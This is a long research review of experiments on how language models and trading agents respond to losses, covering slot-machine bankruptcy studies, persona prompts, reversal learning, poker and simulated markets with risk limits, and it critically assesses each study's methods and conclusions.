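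The slot machine evidence is unclear on whether knowing the odds helps. All four models examined went bankrupt more often when the prompt gave both the payout and the chance of winning, probably because those prompts also contained more additions overall. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that gave both facts had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 points lower. This comparison is also flawed, because a two-addition prompt that gives both facts has no room for a target or an instruction to maximise, while seven of the nine other two-addition prompts contain at least one of these.

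Lee and colleagues told five models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximise expected value. When the models could choose their own stakes up to $70, this information reduced Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero, and Llama's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models had no bankruptcies with or without it.

This is good evidence that Gemini and Gemma had misunderstood the objective or had not worked out that stopping achieved it. It is unclear which, because the instruction included both the objective and the best move. Llama still went bankrupt in nearly half its games after the researchers had told it the best move, so misunderstanding explains only part of its behaviour.

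### Evidence from inside two models

Lee and colleagues also examined the numbers that the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, compute as they read the prompt, before writing a decision. They first tested whether these internal numbers helped predict what share of its balance a model would stake, beyond what the balance and round number already predicted. In the slot-machine games, the internal numbers accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma and 11% in Llama. The researchers suggest using this weak signal only for monitoring.

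When the researchers strengthened the internal pattern they had used for prediction, the stakes stayed the same, so prediction alone doesn't show that a pattern affects the bet.

They then built a second pattern from the difference between the model's internal numbers before unusually bold bets and before unusually cautious ones. Removing it cut Gemma's average stake from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Strengthening it raised stakes, and in Gemma the increase was slightly larger after a loss than after a win. Patterns taken from one gambling game also influenced Gemma's choices in others, but only seven of the researchers' ten predictions were correct, and they had set a pass mark of eight beforehand.

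These results establish that researchers can find and weaken something inside each model that influences how much risk it takes when betting. They are much weaker evidence about why the model bets. A model that raised its stakes for good reasons would also have internal differences between its risky and cautious bets, and removing those differences might make it more cautious too.

### Rich and poor personas

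A prompt can give the model a character who would or wouldn't stop gambling. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to play a slot machine as one of three people and recorded 6,950 decisions. Each persona had its own amount of money and its own goal.

| Persona | Starting money | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 |
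| Middle-income | $500 | Achieve steady growth while managing risk | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve finances | 37.4 |

Each persona played 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds on each of three machines. A win on any machine paid double the stake. The first machine paid out half the time, so a player would break even on average. The second paid out 35% of the time, for an average loss of 30 cents per dollar bet. The third started with a 40% chance of winning, which rose by five percentage points after each consecutive loss, up to 80%. The model was not told how any of the machines worked.

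Stopping is therefore less clearly the right choice here than in the study by Lee and colleagues. On the third machine, if the chance of winning resets after a win, betting the same amount every time loses about 10% on average. But a player who bets only after three straight losses has at least a 55% chance of winning, so raising the stake after losses would make sense for anyone who had worked out the machine's rule.

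The rich persona almost never placed a bet. A session's round count includes the decision to stop, and the number of recorded bets implies that this persona made only about 16 in 150 sessions. The poor persona seems to have chosen to stop in only about five of its 150 sessions, with the rest ending when it ran out of money or reached the 50-round limit.

The rich and poor personas show little about how the model reacts to a loss, because the rich one generally left before it could lose anything and the poor one kept playing regardless. The poor persona also kept its stakes small and steady after both wins and losses, which counts as persisting. The middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses, which is the opposite of loss chasing.

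GPT-4.1 also learned little from the results. Its average fairness score was 60 out of 100 for the machine that won half the time and 54 for the one that won 35% of the time. The poor persona's estimate of the risk barely changed between the first and last rounds. Dubedy takes this as a sign that the opening prompt shapes the model's behaviour more than the evidence from play does.

Dubedy offers two possible explanations for the gap between the personas. GPT-4.1 may have learned from human writing a general pattern in which people take more risks when they feel behind, or it may be completing a stereotype of how rich and poor people gamble. Dubedy argues that the behaviour goes beyond the prompt, which did not require the poor persona to play 34 times as long as the rich one.

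The second reading is more convincing, but the model may simply be following the goal it was given. The rich persona's goal is close to an instruction to leave, and the poor persona's goal is an instruction to take risks. The personas' starting money also differs by a factor of 200, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wealth from that of the goal. To find a disposition, a researcher would need to give every persona the same goal, or keep the different goals and give every persona the same starting money.

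*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) gives some reason to think the goal accounted for most of the effect. In that study, 28 models stated how much they would pay to enter the St. Petersburg game. The game's possible prizes grow so fast that its average payoff is infinite, but people will usually pay only a small amount to play. Changing the model's stated wealth or occupation often had weak or inconsistent effects. The task involves one price and no series of losses, so it is only indirect evidence about Dubedy's players.

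If an owner prompts a trading agent to act as a hungry young trader, the agent may trade like one and lose real money. The remedy would be to rewrite the prompt, and the losses would not show that GPT-4.1 has a gambling problem of its own.

Dubedy's results also matter for interpreting the keyword counts in the slot-machine study. GPT-4.1 had to report an emotion and a strategy with each decision. When playing the poor persona on the machine with a 35% chance of winning, it described itself as both "cautious" and "risk-seeking" 302 times. Dubedy suspects that the model decides first and then adds an emotion that fits the character. If so, a model that writes about recovering its losses may be writing what a gambler would say, regardless of what led it to bet.

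### The word "addiction"

*Will large language models become gambling addicts?* (2025), an economist's blog post, quotes the first version of the slot-machine study as concluding that AI systems have developed "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level". The newest version of the study keeps its title but more cautiously describes behaviour that resembles clinical criteria for pathological gambling. It also compares the problem with failures familiar from AI safety research, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal.

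There is a case for borrowing from research on gamblers. Lee and colleagues used it to decide what to look for, including chasing, a belief in patterns and an illusion of control, and they found examples of all three. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, told Newsweek that the models aren't people, "but they also don't behave like simple machines," a fair summary that WDEF's *Study Finds Popular AI Bots Show Signs Of Gambling Addiction* repeats.

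Still, "addiction" is the wrong word for what these experiments measured. Addiction develops over time and persists from one day to the next, often despite attempts to stop. The models began every game with no memory of the last one, and nothing in the experiments trained them to gamble more. Adding a sentence to the prompt or changing the betting rule also changed their behaviour sharply. Gemini almost never went bankrupt when the researchers told it that stopping was best, whereas such advice rarely cures a gambling disorder.

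"Failure to halt" describes the result better and suggests easier remedies. The agent's owner can state the objective, make stopping an acceptable outcome and fix the stake before play begins.

### Whether newer models would stop

All six models in the slot-machine study are old and small by late-2026 standards. Four are cheaper versions of commercial models from 2024 and 2025, and the other two have only eight and nine billion parameters. GPT-4.1, used in Dubedy's study, is larger but also dates from 2025.

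Newer models do better on simple gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* offered models single choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with the payoffs stated. When the gamble paid less on average than the sure amount, GPT-4o mini took it 53.6% of the time. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and three other recent models, including GPT-5 nano, took it between 0.2% and 10% of the time. GPT-5 nano is very small, so size alone can't explain the improvement.

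A model that turns down one bad bet may still choose badly after ten losses and a prompt about reaching a target. Progress from one model to the next has also been uneven. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) asked older OpenAI models to choose between a certain loss and a gamble that might avoid it. GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. More gambling wasn't always a mistake, because an agent that maximised its average result would have accepted a quarter of the gambles.

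No published study appears to have repeated the slot-machine games on the leading models of 2026. The closest is *KALEI* (Videnov, 2026), which tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on dozens of gambling games but reported composite scores instead of how often each model stopped or went bankrupt.

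## Learning experiments in which a loss signals a change

On a slot machine with fixed odds, a loss carries no information about the next spin. In other tasks, a loss may mean that something has changed, such as a supplier becoming unreliable, and the right response to repeated losses is to adapt. Psychologists study this with reversal learning tasks. In the two-option version, a player repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which wins more often, and at some point their odds swap without warning.

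Researchers usually track two habits. Win-stay is repeating a choice that has just paid, and lose-shift is leaving one that has not. Suppose a player chooses between planets E and V:

| Trial | Choice | Result | Next choice | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | Win | E | Win-stay |
| 2 | E | Loss | E | Staying after a loss |
| 3 | E | Loss | V | Lose-shift |
| 4 | V | Win | V | Win-stay |
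| 5 | V | Loss | V | Staying after a loss |

The player stayed after both wins and left after one of three losses, so its win-stay rate is 100% and its lose-shift rate is 33%. Staying after a loss isn't always persisting, since the player may have become less confident in E without yet thinking V is better.

### How many losses should it take?

Suppose the better option wins 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. A loss is four times as likely on the worse option, so each loss cuts the odds that the player is choosing the better one to a quarter, and each win multiplies them by four. *Impulsivity Relates to Multi-Trial Choice Strategy in Probabilistic Reversal Learning* describes a learner that updates its belief this way after each result, using Bayes' rule, and allows for the options swapping between trials.

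How soon this learner should leave depends on how often the options swap. After a long run of wins, the answers are:

| Chance of a swap before each trial | Losses in a row before leaving |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 30% | 1 |

In the 10% case, the learner is 87% sure that its option is the better one before the first loss, 60% sure after it and 32% sure after the second. Both options are equally informative about which one is better, so planning ahead would not change the learner's choices. Short-sightedness is therefore a poor explanation for mistakes in this simple version of the task.

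Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, compared simple rules for when to leave an option in a task where one option was rewarded 75% of the time and the other 25%. Leaving after two unrewarded choices in a row earned the most. When the better option was always rewarded and the other never was, leaving after one unrewarded choice was best.

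When the two options win 80% and 20% of the time, a player that follows the two-loss rule switches after only 17% of its losses on the better option and 44% on the worse one. A lose-shift rate well below one half can therefore mean that the player is sensibly tolerating noise. The number of trials the player takes to switch after the odds swap is more informative, and under the two-loss rule it should average less than three.

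### Three models and a group of people

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.2 a task of this kind. Each choice of planet won or lost 100 gold coins. In the game's three states, planet E won 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, and planet V won 20%, 50% and 80%, respectively.

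The state changed once at least seven of the player's last ten choices were of the target planet, or after at most 16 trials. The target was usually the better planet, but in the 50:50 state it was the one that had been worse before. The states followed the same cycle throughout in the fixed schedule, while in the random schedule the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials under each schedule.

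| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Trials in a row on the old best planet | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3 | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3 | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | Not stated | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

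All three models repeated their choice after more than 93% of wins. None of the players did very well. Guessing would win 125 times on average, and a player told the odds before every choice would win about 175 times at best.

DeepSeek's behaviour is clearly a fault. It switched planets after about one loss in 28. Under the random schedule, it won 118 times, close to the roughly 110 wins a player would get by always choosing the same planet. Under the fixed schedule, it did much worse than that. In each state that had a better planet, it spent an average of 13 or 14 trials on the wrong one, even though no state lasted more than 16 trials. It may have switched so late that the planets soon swapped again.

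The evidence that Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 ignored losses is weaker. Their lose-shift rates fall within the range that the two-loss rule would produce, so the rates alone don't show it. However, both models were too slow to switch under the fixed schedule. They stayed on the old planet for about seven trials, more than twice as long as an agent following that rule would.

The models' longer runs on the old planet under the random schedule may partly reflect how the study counted them. By its written definition, the count includes staying on a planet that was best before a 50:50 stretch and is best again after it. That should happen in about a quarter of the relevant cases under the random schedule and never under the fixed one. Wang and colleagues see the longer runs as a sign that unpredictability made the models more rigid, but the counting method would help explain why the models appeared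 more rigid and yet won more.

The human players are not an ideal standard either. The human data come from *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023), in which paid online participants played by the same rules. The study excluded anyone who chose the better option less than 55% of the time, which makes the human results look better. People also had to remember what had happened, while the models received a full written history. The human lose-shift rate of 49.5% is higher than the two-loss rule would produce even on the worse option, so people probably switched too readily.

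The models were told in the prompt that the better planet might change several times and that even the better planet would sometimes lose, so missing instructions alone can't explain poor understanding of the task. They also had to answer with one letter and no explanation, so the results may not apply to models that write out their reasoning first.

To tell whether a model that stays after losses is making a mistake or being reasonably patient, researchers would need to run an ideal learner on that model's own history and check whether the model left when the evidence favoured leaving. How often the odds change matters for this test. *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (Ma and Hermundstad, 2024) compared an ideal learner with one that switches after every loss in a similar foraging task. The two performed about equally well when the odds changed often, so frequent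 changes make good and crude strategies hard to tell apart by their results.

### What the fitted learning models add

Two players can have similar lose-shift rates for different reasons. To look for these, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to the choices. It gives each option a value and updates the chosen one after every result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

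A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. The model has separate learning rates for wins and losses, and a third number for how consistently the player picks the option with the higher value. The table shows the estimates under the random schedule and two consequences calculated from them.

| Player | Learning rate, wins | Learning rate, losses | A value of 0.5 after one loss | Chance of choosing an option valued 0.5 higher |
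|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 98% |
| Gemini-3 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 97% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.76 | −0.63 | 66% |

On this account, DeepSeek barely learns from losses. Gemini-3 learns about as much from losses as from wins, but it nearly always picks the option that currently looks better, even when the difference is modest. People change their estimates sharply after each result and choose much less consistently.

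If this is right, the two problems need different remedies. Wang and colleagues suggest making a model that neglects losses explain what each loss implies about the current state. For a model that dismisses the alternative, they suggest an explicit assessment of the unchosen option on every trial.

The estimates depend on the form of the learning model. In a second version, a win on one planet also lowers the value of the other, and a loss raises it. With this version, the estimate of Gemini-3's learning rate for losses fell from 0.26 to 0.15. The results also suggested that Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 keep choosing the same planet partly because each win lowers the value they give the other one. This explanation is plausible, but Schaaf and colleagues could barely recover the strength of this effect when they simulated players with known settings in the same task. Wang and colleagues warn against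 treating the estimates as psychological constants.

Neither version includes inertia, a tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its result. A player with strong inertia would look like one that neglects losses. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) includes a program fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's play in repeated rock-paper-scissors that has an inertia term. The program also has separate learning rates for wins and losses, a rate at which old estimates fade, and several terms for predicting the opponent. Adding inertia to the reversal-learning fits would help show whether DeepSeek discounts losses or just repeats its last choice.

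A model can also adjust its probabilities in response to results without changing its choice. In *S1CogBench* (2026), a model called Minitaur picked the same option on all 800 trials of a task in which the better option switched. The probability it gave that option varied between 56% and 93%.

### Rigidity in other tasks

Rarely switching after a loss does little harm when the odds stay fixed. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave three older models 100 choices between two options with fixed 75% and 25% chances of paying out. With the least random settings, the models switched options after only 1% to 10% of losses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 still collected 73 and 74 rewards on average, compared with the 75 expected from always choosing the better option.

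When both options paid 25% of the time, the same models chose one option at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of runs. This did not lower their rewards, since the options were equal, but it shows that they commit to a choice without good evidence for it. Making the outputs more random did not make the models explore sensibly. At the most random setting, Gemini-2.5 switched options after 51% of losses in the 75:25 game, and its rewards fell to 50, no better than guessing.

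The prompt can make rigidity worse. In *Prompt Carefully! ChatGPT Displays Rule-Based Insensitivity to Contingencies*, four models chose which of two opponents to play at rock-paper-scissors. One opponent gave them a 70% chance of winning for the first 40 rounds and a 15% chance for the next 40. Some prompts described an opponent's skill, for example by stating that the opponent who was easier at first was not very good. Such statements made all four models less sensitive to the reversal. The effect was larger in GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast than in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The effect of extended reasoning varied by model.

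This result supports the idea that agents persist partly because they misunderstand the task, although here the prompt caused the misunderstanding. If an owner tells an agent that a strategy works, the agent may reasonably trust that statement over a few losses. The owner could improve the prompt by stating when the claim was true and what evidence should overturn it.

Other experiments show that rigidity is common but not universal. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting task in which the correct rule changes. Most of the models beat the human participants, but their errors came mainly from sticking to the old rule. In the reversal task in *S1CogBench*, three models chose the new best option 83% to 91% of the time in trials 15 to 19 after a swap, while four others chose it 43% to 55% of the time.

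Some older models tended to overreact to losses rather than underreact. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports a strong bias towards recent outcomes, and *Reflection-Bench* (2024) gives an example of GPT-4o switching after each loss while missing the larger pattern.

Agents that use software tools face a similar problem when a tool they have relied on stops working well. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changes which group of tools is reliable several times in a run, and measures continued use of the old group separately from adoption of the new one. It also tests a prompt as a remedy, but the prompt does not work well on some models, such as Xiaomi's MiMo.

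### Poker and stable attitudes to risk

A model might also react to losses by becoming more or less willing to take risks in general. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures this willingness in no-limit Texas Hold'em poker, where players receive two private cards and bet before any shared cards appear. The measure, Participation, is the share of hands in which a model voluntarily puts in chips at that stage, excluding the blinds, which are bets the rules force some players to make.

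Six models each played 30 blocks of 100 hands against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini-3.1-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered between 18% and 23%. The models differed more from each other than each did from block to block. Four of the six did not change significantly when they played against different models, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious.

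Rong and colleagues interpret these patterns as stable profiles. The patterns are good evidence that models differ in how readily they enter a hand, but they don't show that earlier losses have no effect on this. The prompt described only the current hand, and in the published examples players start each hand with a full stack of chips, even hundreds of hands into a run, so the models had no record of their losses to react to.

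In the test closest to a loss, one player started with 500 or 100 chips instead of 1,000. Most models entered fewer hands with the smaller stacks. GPT-5.4 still entered many but raised less often with the smallest stack, and Gemini barely changed. Rong and colleagues conclude that most models became more cautious rather than taking desperate risks. This is evidence of how models play with few chips, but a small stack also changes which hands are worth playing, so the caution may simply be good strategy.

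A model that starts with 100 chips has not lost 900, so this test, like the slot-machine study, can't identify loss chasing.

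## Simulated markets: what trading agents do after losing money

Unlike the poker players, trading agents usually see a record of their losses. In some simulated markets, the agents trade with each other and their orders set the price. In others, they trade at recorded prices from a real market, so their orders don't affect the price.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell assets that have risen since they bought them and keep assets that have fallen. Suppose an investor paid 10 for one share and 20 for another, and both now trade at 15 with the same prospects. Taxes aside, the purchase prices shouldn't affect which one the investor sells. An investor who sells the first to collect a profit and keeps the second to avoid accepting a loss shows the disposition effect.

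Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, looked for this effect in fourteen models from 2024 and 2025. Some of their markets contained 20 copies of one model, and others contained 12 copies each of two models. Every agent started with 100 in cash and four shares, and traded for 20 periods after three practice periods. Cash earned 5% interest per period. A share paid either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal chances, so 0.7 on average, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. Throughout the game, a share was therefore worth

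0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14

The prompt gave the agents this calculation and told them that their only objective was to maximise their final wealth.

Ouyang and Sui recorded whether each agent tried to sell more shares than it tried to buy in each period, and whether the latest price was above the agent's average purchase price. They counted the starting shares as bought at 14. Agents with a gain were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers, after allowing for differences between agents, periods and simulations. When Ouyang and Sui also allowed for the agents' own price forecasts, the difference was 3.3 points. With about 61,000 to 65,000 observations, neither result is likely to be due to chance, but the effect is modest.

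Selling after a gain may also be partly sensible. An agent that still holds only its original shares has a gain when the price is above 14, which is also when a share costs more than it is worth. At a price of 20, a share pays 0.7 per period on average, while 20 in cash earns 1, so an agent that expects the price to stay at 20 should sell. The analysis includes the agents' forecasts but not the price, so it can't fully separate a disposition effect from selling overpriced shares. It also compares agents that have a gain with all the others, including those that have neither a gain nor a loss. The result is therefore better evidence that agents sell winners than that they hold on to losers.

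The agents also expected recent price changes to continue, and they sold more when they expected lower prices. After a 10% fall in the latest period, their forecasts for the price ten periods ahead were 4 to 6 percentage points lower. An agent whose shares have fallen therefore has a forecast that favours selling but, if the disposition effect is real, is also reluctant to sell at a loss.

Ouyang and Sui suspect that the models absorbed these habits from human writing, but they don't settle on a cause. The training text includes finance textbooks that describe the disposition effect, so a model could reproduce it without anything resembling a dislike of losses. Ouyang and Sui argue against simple copying partly because price bubbles arose from the agents' interaction. That argument is weaker for the disposition effect, which they measured in individual agents' orders.

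They also tested whether instructions could change the agents' habits. For each of twenty habits and ways of reasoning, they wrote one instruction to encourage it and one to discourage it, and gave each instruction to every agent in a market. The outcomes they report appear to be average market prices, with 16.96 as the average without an added instruction.

| Target of the instruction | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
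|---|---|---|
| Disposition effect | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Expecting recent price changes to continue | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

Discouraging the disposition effect made no clear difference to prices, while discouraging the belief that price changes will continue brought the average price much closer to 14. These results describe market prices and don't show whether the agents sold fewer winners. An instruction that stopped agents from selling winners might even enlarge a bubble, because those sales help hold prices down. Encouraging loss aversion brought the price closer to 14 than any of the other 39 instructions did, so a well-priced market doesn't prove that its traders respond well to losses.

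An agent's own notes can also contain something like the disposition effect. In the simulated accounts run by Zhao and colleagues, one agent with persistent memory kept retrieving two rules. The first was to hold a cryptocurrency position down 2% to 4% if it involved no borrowed money. The second was to consider trimming a position up 3% to 8% if a common indicator suggested the price had risen too fast. The agent kept its Ether, missed a rally in another cryptocurrency, and gained about 0.3% over the period. Both rules are based on more than the purchase price, but together they favour keeping small losers and selling small winners.

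### Agents with an assigned dislike of losses

In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents abandon a trading style after poor results. The agents traded five large American stocks at recorded 2024 prices, using either a technical style, based on price and volume, or a fundamental style, based on company accounts. Every ten trading days, each agent chose to keep its style or switch to the other.

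The researchers ran 32 agents on each of four models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-72B. The 32 agents covered every combination of starting style and four assigned traits, one of which was loss aversion. For each model, the prompt described strong loss aversion for 16 agents and weak loss aversion for the other 16.

Each agent's score was an average over the ten-day blocks after which it kept its style. Each of these blocks counted as the drop in return since the previous block, or as zero if the return had not fallen. Suppose an agent's returns in four blocks are 5%, 3%, −4% and −3%. If it never switches, its score is the average of 2, 7 and 0, which is 3. If it switches after the −4% block, that block is excluded and its score is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1.

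The score is a rough measure of staying after losses. In this example, the agent gets 2 points for staying after a profitable block, because 3% is less than 5%, and none for staying after the 3% loss.

Comparing each of the 16 strongly loss-averse agents with each of the other 16 gives 256 pairs. With GPT-4o mini, the strongly loss-averse agent had the higher score in 84% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 79% for Gemini and Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. All of these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

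This is good evidence that all four models followed the assigned trait. Agents given the strong version of the prompt were instructed to "postpone major switches and decisions" after losses, and to hold or even add to losing positions in the hope of breaking even. Agents given the weak version were instructed to cut losers decisively and ignore the purchase price. Those with the strong version switched less readily after poor blocks.

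The models followed the other traits less reliably. Only Qwen clearly followed an instruction to join the majority, only GPT-4o mini clearly followed one to catch up with the more profitable style, and no model clearly followed one to react to mispriced shares. Loss aversion may have been easier to follow because the agent mostly had to keep doing what it was already doing, while the other traits required it to act on particular information.

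The comparison can't show how a model behaves without an assigned trait. Li and colleagues also ran GPT-4o mini agents without traits and split them randomly into two groups. One group scored higher in 52% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two random groups should behave alike whether the model usually stays or usually switches after a loss, so this result checks the method but doesn't measure the model's own tendency. Researchers could measure that tendency by comparing how often agents without traits switched after losing blocks and after winning ones.

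The design also discouraged halting, because the daily prompt asked agents to buy or sell and told them to minimise holding. At each review, the agent saw how much the other style had earned over the same short period, which might encourage it to judge a strategy on ten days of results.

### Bad timing in response to recent prices

An agent that sells after a stock's price falls avoids further losses if the price keeps falling, but misses the recovery if it rises. *RetailAgent* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of timing. The agents saw an anonymised history of a stock's price within a day and repeatedly chose whether to hold the stock or stay out of it for the next interval.

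Profit alone is a poor measure of timing, because an agent that holds a rising stock most of the time will usually make money. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared returns when the agent held the stock with returns when it stayed out, after removing the effect of how often it held the stock. In the made-up example below, the agent buys after a rise and otherwise stays out.

| Interval | Return on the stock | Agent's choice | Agent's return |
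|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | Out | 0 |
| 2 | −1% | Hold | −1% |
| 3 | +2% | Out | 0 |
| 4 | 0% | Hold | 0 |
| 5 | +3% | Out | 0 |
| 6 | 0% | Hold | 0 |

The stock's returns add up to a 6% gain, while the agent's add up to a 1% loss. The agent held the stock in three of the six intervals, and holding it in three intervals chosen at random would have gained 3% on average. Its timing therefore cost it 4 percentage points. Another agent that held the stock in every interval except the fifth would have gained 3%, but holding it in five intervals chosen at random would have gained 5% on average. That agent's timing would have cost it 2 points even though it made a profit.

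Zhang and colleagues found persistently bad timing across different model families, time horizons and ways of presenting the prices. The effect became much weaker when they shuffled the order of the agents' saved decisions. Shuffling doesn't change the number of decisions to hold, so the effect came mostly from when the agents held the stock rather than how often.

An agent that chose at random should score about zero. A consistently negative score suggests that the agents were reacting to the price history in a systematic but unhelpful way. They may have bought after rises that soon reversed, or after falls that continued. The score alone doesn't show which they did, and the two mistakes need opposite corrections. Another trader who could predict the agents' choices might also profit from them.

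Giving the agents their own written memories made them more likely to repeat an action. On days when an agent held the stock at some times and stayed out at others, its timing was worse with these memories. Notes about past trades may therefore reinforce a bad rule instead of helping the agent correct it. Agents could only hold the stock or stay out, so the experiment could not test whether they would raise their stakes to recover a loss.

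Waiting for prices to recover before buying can still limit drawdowns. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), where models write programs to trade recorded prices, a program by the model Astra stayed in cash on 75% of trading days in 2024. It bought nothing until 28 February, three weeks after the market reached its low. Over January and February, its maximum drawdown was 1.7%, compared with 29.6% for the market. But it captured only 16% of the rebound from the low, while a program by another model, Terra, captured 73%. Astra's program finished the year up 10.7%, and the market finished up 17%. An owner's preference between these results would depend on how much drawdown they could accept.

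### When a risk layer cuts the trade

A risk layer can limit losses regardless of what the model proposes. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, asked whether the model also changes its next proposals. Xue's software, TradeArena, records what the model proposed, what the risk layer allowed and what the model proposed the following week.

The main comparison used the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ether, with one decision a week for 52 weeks of recorded prices. Xue measured the model's intended exposure by adding up the shares of the account it wanted to put into each asset, counting bets on a fall as positive. Suppose a model proposes 60% in Bitcoin, 50% in Ether and 30% in the index. Its intended exposure is 1.4, or 140% of the account. With a cap of 35% per asset, the default in Xue's tests, the risk layer would cut the first two to 35%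 and leave the third alone. The gap between intention and approval would be

0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40

Xue turns this gap into a calibration score by dividing it by the intended exposure and subtracting the result from 1. Here the score is 1 − (0.40 ÷ 1.40), or 0.71. A model that always proposes portfolios within the limits scores 1.

Five models took part, and the risk layer intervened in more than half of the weeks for each of them.

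| Model | Weeks with an intervention | Average exposure proposed that week | Average exposure proposed next week | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 1.28 | 0.80 | −30.8% | 34.4% |
| GLM-5 | 38 | 1.47 | 1.19 | −30.6% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 1.42 | 1.14 | −23.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 1.46 | 1.28 | −16.9% | 25.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 1.40 | 1.23 | −12.5% | 22.8% |

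All five agents proposed less exposure on average in the week after an intervention. The larger an agent's cut, the lower its return, with Gemini cutting the most and Kimi the least. All five did worse than a simple fixed rule, which gained 1.5% with a maximum drawdown of 13%.

A model that has lost more money has more reason to become cautious, so we can't conclude that cutting exposure caused the losses. The ranking is also unreliable because each model had only one run, on the same price history. Xue reports a second Gemini result, apparently under the same conditions, with a 19.9% loss that would move it from last place to third. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) likewise found that a single year-long run was not enough to distinguish most models.

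The cuts may not be reactions to the risk layer. The layer intervenes mainly when a proposal is large, and an unusually large proposal tends to precede a smaller one even if the intervention has no effect on the model. If a model proposed an exposure of 0.8 or 1.6 at random each week, and the risk layer intervened only at 1.6, the average proposal after an intervention would be 1.2, which looks like a cut of 0.4. This effect could account for Kimi's whole reduction. If its proposals averaged 0.6 in the 11 weeks without an intervention, its average for the year would be about 1.23, the same as its average after an intervention.

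### True, placebo and hidden reports

Xue ran each of the five models under three conditions to test whether they used information from the risk layer. With true feedback, the prompt listed recent cuts, blocked trades, rejected orders and similar events. With placebo feedback, the same fields contained invented values. With hidden feedback, the prompt omitted these fields but kept the market data and account state. All 15 runs lost money.

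The table shows each run's return and the average gap between the proposed and approved portfolios in the last quarter of the year. A smaller gap means the model stayed closer to the limits.

| Model | Return, true | Return, placebo | Return, hidden | Gap, true | Gap, placebo | Gap, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −23.2% | −30.6% | −31.2% | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8% | −20.9% | −24.6% | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
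| Kimi K2.5 | −12.5% | −27.4% | −30.6% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GLM-5 | −30.6% | −30.5% | −29.4% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16.9% | −27.4% | −26.6% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Three models had better returns with true reports than with hidden reports, and two had worse. These differences are hard to interpret because Gemini's two results with true reports differ by 11 percentage points. Only Kimi's 18-point improvement is clearly larger than that, and it also comes from one run per condition.

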